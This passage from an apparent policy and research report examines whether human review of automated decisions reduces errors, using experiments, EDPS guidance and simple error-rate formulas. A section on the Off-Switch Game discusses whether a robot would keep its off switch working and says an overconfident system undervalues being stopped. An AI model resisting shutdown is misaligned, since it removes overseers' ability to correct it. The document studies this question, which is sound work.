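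The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

### Testing reviewers on hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a three-stage experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran in Italy and Germany in 2023.

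The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They measured how well each applicant would do in a job by counting how many sets of four numbers the applicant could add up in five minutes. They measured how reliably each would repay a loan by giving them 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300. Applicants could return any part of the 300 to the lender, and on average they returned 108.

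The researchers then trained programs to predict these results from an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" programs also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" programs left out both, which made them less accurate. In the lending task, for example, accuracy fell from 92 to 85 per cent.

Finally, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair program and a third saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many pluses or minuses an applicant got for being a man or a German. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

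Reviewers who were good at catching unfair outputs would have followed the generic program less often than the fair one, but the professionals followed it no less often. Even when a program graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, whether or not the program was fair, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

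Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a program's advice, more than automation bias. But the programs did influence them. Those who worked alone favoured women over men. Those who used the fair program showed no such preference, and those who used the generic one discriminated against women. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians.

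Reviewers can reject a program's advice often and still be swayed by it, so a high override rate doesn't show that they are correcting the right cases. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 pairs of job candidates, each with a man and an equally good woman. Alone, they choose the woman 520 times. With a program that recommends the man every time, they choose her 480 times. They have overridden the program in 48 per cent of cases, but 40 fewer women get the job than if the reviewers had decided alone.

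The fair program reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. German professionals tended to prefer Germans and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italians, and these preferences affected their choices about as much with a program as without one. In this experiment, leaving gender out of the program did more to make the choices fair than giving reviewers the power to override the program.

Most of the professionals would also have earned significantly more if they had followed either program every time instead of overriding it. Those who saw a program's grades earned no more on average than those who worked alone.

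### Loyalty to the company

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and small workshops. They said they represented their employer's point of view, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and said they seldom learn whether their own decisions or a program's turned out well.

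The participants thought their main contribution was judging things a program can't, such as how an applicant comes across in person. This is plausible, and it resembles the private information that helped call screeners in Allegheny. But in the experiment they saw the same six facts as the generic program and never met the applicants, so the results may underestimate what a recruiter adds after an interview.

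The stakes were also low, since professionals earned about €4 to €6 on average and nobody lost a real job or loan. The professionals chose between two people, whereas a benefits caseworker decides whether one person qualifies. The programs' accuracy figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the programs on a separate group of applicants. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the two professions.

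The experiment shows that experienced professionals don't necessarily protect people from a discriminatory program, even when they have been warned about it and can reject its advice. It can't show that oversight under the AI Act will fail, because the participants weren't trained reviewers of the kind that Article 26 requires. They had no instruction on when to intervene and no colleague to consult.

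### Conditions for the job

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers had formal authority to change the result. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

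In May 2026 the EDPS turned its analysis of such failures into a list of practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, but it is much more specific than the AI Act.

One measure is a maximum workload for each shift. Reviewers should have no other tasks while they review and get breaks after distressing or high-stakes decisions. The checklist sets no specific number of cases, which is sensible because confirming that a photograph shows a car takes less time than deciding whether a family can keep its benefit.

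Reviewers should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system without fear of punishment if they suspect a widespread fault. Article 14 already requires a stop button or something similar. The protection from punishment would have mattered to Colleen Taylor, the Robodebt officer who could only write to her supervisor and a help desk. Halting a benefits system can delay payments that people need, so someone would have to decide quickly whether to restart it.

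To keep reviewers alert, the checklist recommends planting errors among real cases and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A benefits agency could plant a few invented claims with wages reported twice. This would test reviewers only on mistakes the agency had thought of, and the agency would have to make sure that no planted error affected a real claimant.

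The organisation should also examine a sample of its decision logs, for example 10 per cent, including favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Sampling can reveal a pattern that no single reviewer would notice. But the EDPS points out that sampling comes too late for people a decision has already harmed, and may not help those outside the sample. The EDPS suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is less certain.

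For decisions with legal effects or a large impact on someone's rights, the checklist calls for more than one independent reviewer and a procedure for settling disagreements. This covers far more decisions than the AI Act's two-person rule, which applies to biometric identification. The second reviewer can either check the first one's decision or judge the case without seeing that decision. The latter takes more work but prevents the first opinion from influencing the second. Neither arrangement helps much if both reviewers have the same bias, as two German bankers assessing an Italian applicant might.

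The performance measures that the EDPS suggests include the error detection rate and how often reviewers override the system. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues gives reason not to rely on the override rate, because reviewers can override a discriminatory program constantly without making the outcome fair. Planted errors are more informative, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance.

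Regulators face the same choice between measuring what is easy to count and measuring what matters. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can show that a caseworker has an override button, but only an experiment can show whether she uses it on the right claims. Testing every deployer this way would be too costly, but a provider could test typical reviewers before selling a system, and regulators could repeat the test at a few workplaces.

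### Green's case for proof before adoption

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, would require agencies to have such evidence before using an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

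Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and present evidence that its planned form of human review works. It would then submit this justification to public review, and could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would move the burden of proof from the people harmed by a system to the agency that wants to use it.

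The EDPS supports a milder version, in which public evaluation and approval before deployment would complement human review. It also summarises proposals by the legal scholar Johann Laux for designing institutions on the assumption that reviewers may fail. Auditors would serve limited terms, several people would share decisions, and organisations would publish the results of tests of their human oversight.

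Green's first stage would probably have stopped Robodebt, since the 2015 pilots had already shown signs of widespread false debts. His second stage, democratic approval, is less reliable and needs someone independent to check the evidence, because voters given the misleading proposal that went to Australia's cabinet might have approved the scheme too.

Evidence gathered before adoption can also become outdated. An approval based on HMRC's travel data pilot would have covered a process that no longer existed by the full launch. Agencies would therefore need to test human review again whenever they changed the staff or the procedure.

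The proposal could also delay useful systems. Nobody could have shown that Colorado's child protection score reduced injuries without first letting social workers use it. A fair rule would permit a limited trial, preferably randomised, and require approval only before wider use. Some decisions would still have to be made on weaker evidence because the harm is too rare to measure in a trial.

### The affected person, and the case for individual review

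Focusing on reviewers can leave out the person affected by the decision. The cleaner knows that her employer reported two months' wages together, and she has as strong a reason as anyone to get the mistake corrected. Yet Article 14 gives her no role, and an agency could comply with it fully without asking her anything. The EDPS recommends accessible ways to appeal and report errors, and says that organisations should use what they learn to find patterns of harm. A simpler improvement would be to show her the two income figures before the refusal and give her time to explain them.

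But letting affected people respond or appeal can't replace the reviewer, because someone has to check the cases of those who don't. Many people never answered Robodebt's letters, and few older patients in the United States appeal when their insurer stops paying for care.

Institutional approval has a different limit, because approvers judge a system by its results across many cases. A committee could approve the rent program after finding that 98 per cent of its refusals were correct, even though the cleaner's refusal was among the 2 per cent that were wrong. Under Green's argument, agencies could keep individual review if they showed that it works. Allegheny's call screeners provide some evidence that it can, since they partly corrected for a fault that no committee would have known to plan for.

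## How to work out whether human review helps, and how much is needed

To show that human review works, an agency has to count the wrong decisions its reviewers correct and the right decisions they make wrong. It needs three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that reviewers change.

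The errors left after review are the ones reviewers missed plus the ones they added:

errors after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is e. Review removes e × d and adds (1 − e) × f, so it reduces errors only if it removes more than it adds. That condition can be written as:

d ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

The table applies it to 1,000 decisions and a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of wrong outputs and makes 2 per cent of right ones wrong, so her ratio of d to f is 30.

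| | System wrong 2% of the time | System wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 20 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 12 | 120 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 19.6 | 16 |
| Errors after review | 27.6 | 96 |
| Ratio of d to f needed | More than 49 | More than 4 |

The same reviewer more than halves the errors of a poor system and makes a good one worse. A developer who cuts the error rate from 20 to 2 per cent therefore can't assume that the old review process still helps. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, because of automation bias.

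The condition also means that more than half of all overrides must be right. With the better system, only 12 of the reviewer's roughly 32 overrides are right.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a program that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly, supervised by doctors who get 80 per cent right. If a doctor always substituted her own diagnosis, the error rate would double from 10 to 20 per cent. To help, she has to know when to leave the program alone. The share of its wrong diagnoses that she corrects must be more than nine times the share of its right diagnoses that she overturns.

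When a machine is often wrong, almost any competent check is worthwhile. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. If 63.6 per cent of drafts were wrong, the ratio had to exceed only about 0.6. In simulations, editing a draft took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes.

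### When one mistake is worse than another

The basic condition treats all errors as equally harmful. To weight them, multiply the required ratio by the harm of a wrong override divided by the harm of a missed error:

d ÷ f > [(1 − e) ÷ e] × (harm of a wrong override ÷ harm of a missed error)

Suppose 2 per cent of the rent program's refusals are wrong, and a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as paying someone who isn't entitled. The required ratio falls from 49 to 4.9. The reviewer with a ratio of 30 now reduces the harm from 1,000 refusals from 200 units to about 100.

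For the agency's approvals, the weights are reversed, because missing an error means paying someone who isn't entitled, and wrongly overriding an approval means refusing someone who is. If 2 per cent of approvals are also wrong, the required ratio is 490, and the same reviewer would raise the total harm from 20 units to 204. The agency should therefore have her check only refusals.

Someone has to choose the weights, and people will disagree about them, but they may not need to agree on an exact figure. This reviewer's checks on refusals are worthwhile if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong payment (49 ÷ 30). Many people who reject "ten times" would accept that a wrong refusal is at least that much worse.

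The weights also affect how sure a reviewer should be before she overrides. If wrong refusals and wrong approvals are equally harmful, she should override when she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong refusal is ten times as bad as a wrong approval, she should approve a refused claim whenever she thinks the chance that the refusal is wrong is above one in 11. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses a more general version of this calculation, from signal detection theory, which gives a separate value to each of the four possible outcomes. A reviewer who needs less evidence to override will correct more errors but also spoil more right decisions, so d and f depend on her instructions as well as her skill.

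### What a veto is worth

Some reviewers can stop an action but not replace it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this power with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. In the model, stopping has a value of zero.

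Suppose an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −15.

| | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts alone | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| A perfect veto | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| A veto that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 4.5 | 4.7 |
| A veto that is right 60% of the time | 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 4.5 | 2.4 |

In the last two rows, the person allows a good action, or blocks a bad one, with the stated probability. If that probability is q, the veto is worth 11.5q − 4.5, which exceeds 2.5 only when q is above about 61 per cent.

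Again, a more reliable system needs a better reviewer. If the action had a 95 per cent chance of being good, the veto would help only if the person were right at least about 93 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, even though the car may have a fault.

The 61 per cent figure assumes that the person recognises good and bad actions equally well, that checking uses no resources, and that stopping does no harm. If each check used resources worth one unit, the person would need to be right about 70 per cent of the time. If stopping instead did two units of harm, as it might when it delays a benefit payment, the figure would be about 68 per cent. The example also covers only one decision, so it leaves out anything the developers might learn from a veto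 and use later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly studied whether a robot would leave its off switch working. They proved that if the person stops only harmful actions, a robot that aims to benefit the person never does worse by waiting, because it learns from the person's choice whether the action is good. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable, a trade-off that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also examines. An overconfident system would therefore underestimate the value of being stopped, so designers have good reason to decide when a person has a veto instead of letting the system calculate whether one is worthwhile.

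### Checking everything, the doubtful cases or a sample

Reviewing 1,000 decisions a day at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If each person spends six hours a day on files, the agency needs 28 reviewers.

Suppose the system gets 2 per cent of 1,000 decisions wrong and the reviewers' rates are still 60 and 2 per cent. The agency can pick out 150 decisions that are uncertain or would do severe harm if wrong, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors.

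| Decisions reviewed each day | Reviewer hours | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 167 | 12 | 19.6 | 27.6 |
| The 150 uncertain or severe ones | 25 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| A random sample of 50 | 8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 20.4 |

Reviewing every decision costs the most and leaves the most errors. Reviewing only the 150 selected decisions works better because 8 per cent of them are wrong, so the required ratio is 11.5, well below the reviewers' ratio of 30. Fewer than 1 per cent of the other 850 decisions are wrong, so the required ratio for those is about 105, well above 30.

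If a wrong decision would be irreversible, the harm weights can still justify checking every case, but the agency then has to give reviewers enough time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline grades or learned where the AI tended to go wrong.

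Selective review misses the eight errors outside the selected group. A random sample can include those errors too. It corrects very few errors on the day, but it can reveal a pattern. Over 20 working days, the agency would audit 1,000 decisions, of which about 20 would be wrong. If half of those involved wages reported twice, fixing that fault would prevent about ten errors a day, more than twice the net gain from reviewing the 150 selected cases.

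The auditors would have to check more thoroughly than an ordinary reviewer, or they would miss many of the same errors. Each month, state auditors for SNAP, the US food benefit programme, re-examine the files of a random sample of households, interview the recipients again and collect new information. Auditors can also supply the harm weights. In the hospital project described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

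How an agency selects cases can affect its costs more than how many reviewers it hires. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated two methods for the 27 states and other jurisdictions where payment errors were at least 6 per cent of benefits. From October 2027, states with error rates that high will have to pay part of the benefits. In one method, reviewers searched for mistakes in the cases with the highest risk scores. In the other, an AI tool flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip.

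Risk scores alone brought 25 jurisdictions below 6 per cent, flags alone brought 19, and the two together brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both got below 6 per cent, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer needs five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80 per cent of the real errors flagged. Searching one part of a file was assumed to take ten minutes and succeed half the time. It is still unknown whether an AI tool could flag errors this reliably. In the simulation, a failed check also leaves the payment unchanged, so f is zero and review can never do harm. A flag also can't help a reviewer find a job that the applicant never mentioned.

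Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's. A likely explanation is that the second system was better at identifying its own doubtful cases. At 1,000 decisions a day and ten minutes per review, the first system would need 16 more hours of reviewers' time each day.

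### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The planted errors that the EDPS recommends to keep reviewers alert can also measure d. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

The true rate could therefore easily be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Halving the margin to about 7 points takes four times as many planted errors. Fifty planted errors are enough to tell good reviewers from very poor ones, but not to rank two who catch 55 and 65 per cent.

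The false override rate is harder to measure because it is small. Suppose the reviewers also see 500 decisions that the agency knows are right, and wrongly change ten. The estimate of f is 2 per cent, with a margin of about 1.2 points. Even if d were exactly 60 per cent, the ratio of d to f could be anything from about 19 to 78. If the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the agency wouldn't know whether the ratio exceeds 49.

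Auditing overrides takes less work. If the agency examines 100 overrides and finds that 38 were right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The true share is very probably below half, which would mean that overrides add more errors than they correct. At 32 overrides a day, the reviewers would produce 100 cases in just over three days. The audit shows whether review reduces errors, but not how many errors reviewers miss, which planted errors can measure.

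Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were passages that Litvak had deleted. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. An agency testing human reviewers would face both problems, and its tests should include missing information as well as wrong entries.

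Human reviewers may miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, both where information was wrong and where it was missing. If a reviewer catches 30 per cent of errors and the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, review adds more errors than it removes once she spoils more than about 0.6 per cent of the correct outputs.

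The agency also has to repeat the test, because a detection rate from the first week of training is a poor guide to the rate in the sixth month. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola describes his own research, in which tools that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time and notice even obvious errors less. He recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after long exposure and under time pressure.

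### Experiments on people working with machines

Two tasks from the same research project show that the benefit of human review depends heavily on the reviewer. In both, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so the required ratio was 2.7. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI's help, which was better than either alone.

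*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It reports differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

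The newer evidence follows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results vary widely between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict how a particular benefits office would do.

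If the law or the risks rule out full automation, the fair comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and AI usually helps. An agency that already runs an automated system and wants to add reviewers should compare the system's performance with and without them. Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both people alone and the system alone as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above catching errors or taking over from a failed system.

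Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people can adjust a recommendation. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had done in a maths test. Before each set of pupils, they chose whether to get recommendations from an algorithm or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and others could adjust it.

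People who could make adjustments chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their answers. But their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when nobody could change anything. They also adjusted the worst recommendations less often than the others (60 per cent versus 64 per cent), and by smaller amounts. This is a problem for the more realistic version of the off-switch model, which assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

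The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants saw the same nine facts as the algorithm. A reviewer with extra information, like Allegheny's call screeners, has a better chance of improving on the system. The experiment still suggests that the power to override a system can make people more willing to accept it without making its results more accurate.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that wrong advice from a supposed AI affected how people judged defendants. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a way to combine human and AI judgements without this influence. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

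Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets, on topics from skin cancer to fake news, to calculate how this method would have performed. It would have been about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person sided with a correct AI 71 per cent of the time.

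The method is worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who received the wrong advice directly rejected it 80 per cent of the time. The method does better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. On these figures, its advantage would disappear if errors in the cases the AI got wrong were about three times as harmful as errors in the cases it got right.

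It also takes more staff time. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, so 1,000 decisions would need roughly 1,330 human judgements, or 222 hours at ten minutes each. An agency could reduce this time by using the method only for selected cases, with its most experienced staff as the second reviewers.

### Why experts on familiar tasks may defer less

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias in professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, the evidence for it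 was much weaker.

Experts can often judge a case from the raw information, and they have a reason to care about the answer. They also tend to form a view before they consult the system, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on a recommendation more when they see it first. But the comparison covers few studies, which differed in many other ways, and expert radiologists reading mammograms became less accurate after wrong AI suggestions. Many American judges' decisions on pretrial release show that expertise doesn't ensure useful overrides either.

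Routine review can also remove the conditions that keep experts alert. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked a sample of an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they still didn't know whether their corrections made a difference. An agency can reduce some of this uncertainty for its own reviewers by telling them what happened after their overrides.

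### What the sums leave out

A calculation based only on errors leaves out the value of being heard. Suppose the cleaner isn't entitled to help with her rent, and a caseworker listens to her, explains the two income figures and confirms the refusal. The review hasn't changed the number of errors, but the agency has treated her with more respect than if it had only sent a letter. She also knows what she would have to show to win an appeal.

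People value human involvement partly because they expect someone to consider their circumstances, explain the decision and answer for it. In-Mind warns that a reviewer's presence can create this expectation without meeting it. If a doctor can't explain or change the program's diagnosis, her approval may only make patients trust it more than they should.

An agency can offer people a hearing without having staff check every file. If 100 of the 1,000 people affected each day want to talk to someone, and each conversation takes 20 minutes, the conversations take about 33 staff hours a day, compared with 167 for reviewing every file. The staff who hold them would also need the authority to change the decision.

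The total number of errors also doesn't show who suffers them. Reviewers could correct 12 mistakes that affected one group and add 8 that affect another. The total would fall by four, but the second group would be worse off. To detect this, an agency has to calculate e, d and f separately for each group, which takes many more audited cases.

In some decisions, such as a medic's choice between two patients or a judge's choice to show mercy to a young defendant, no answer counts as an error. The formulas can't be used until someone decides which answers are wrong. If a manager decides this, d may measure how closely reviewers follow the manager's views.

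An agency could have five experienced caseworkers read the same 200 files independently. If all five agree on 150, it can use those to measure how often reviewers catch wrong decisions and how often they overturn correct ones, although the caseworkers may share a prejudice. For the other 50, it can check whether the reviewer considered what the claimant said, gave a reason the claimant could dispute, and applied the same reason to similar claims. It shouldn't settle those files by majority vote and then record every reviewer who disagrees with the majority as mistaken.
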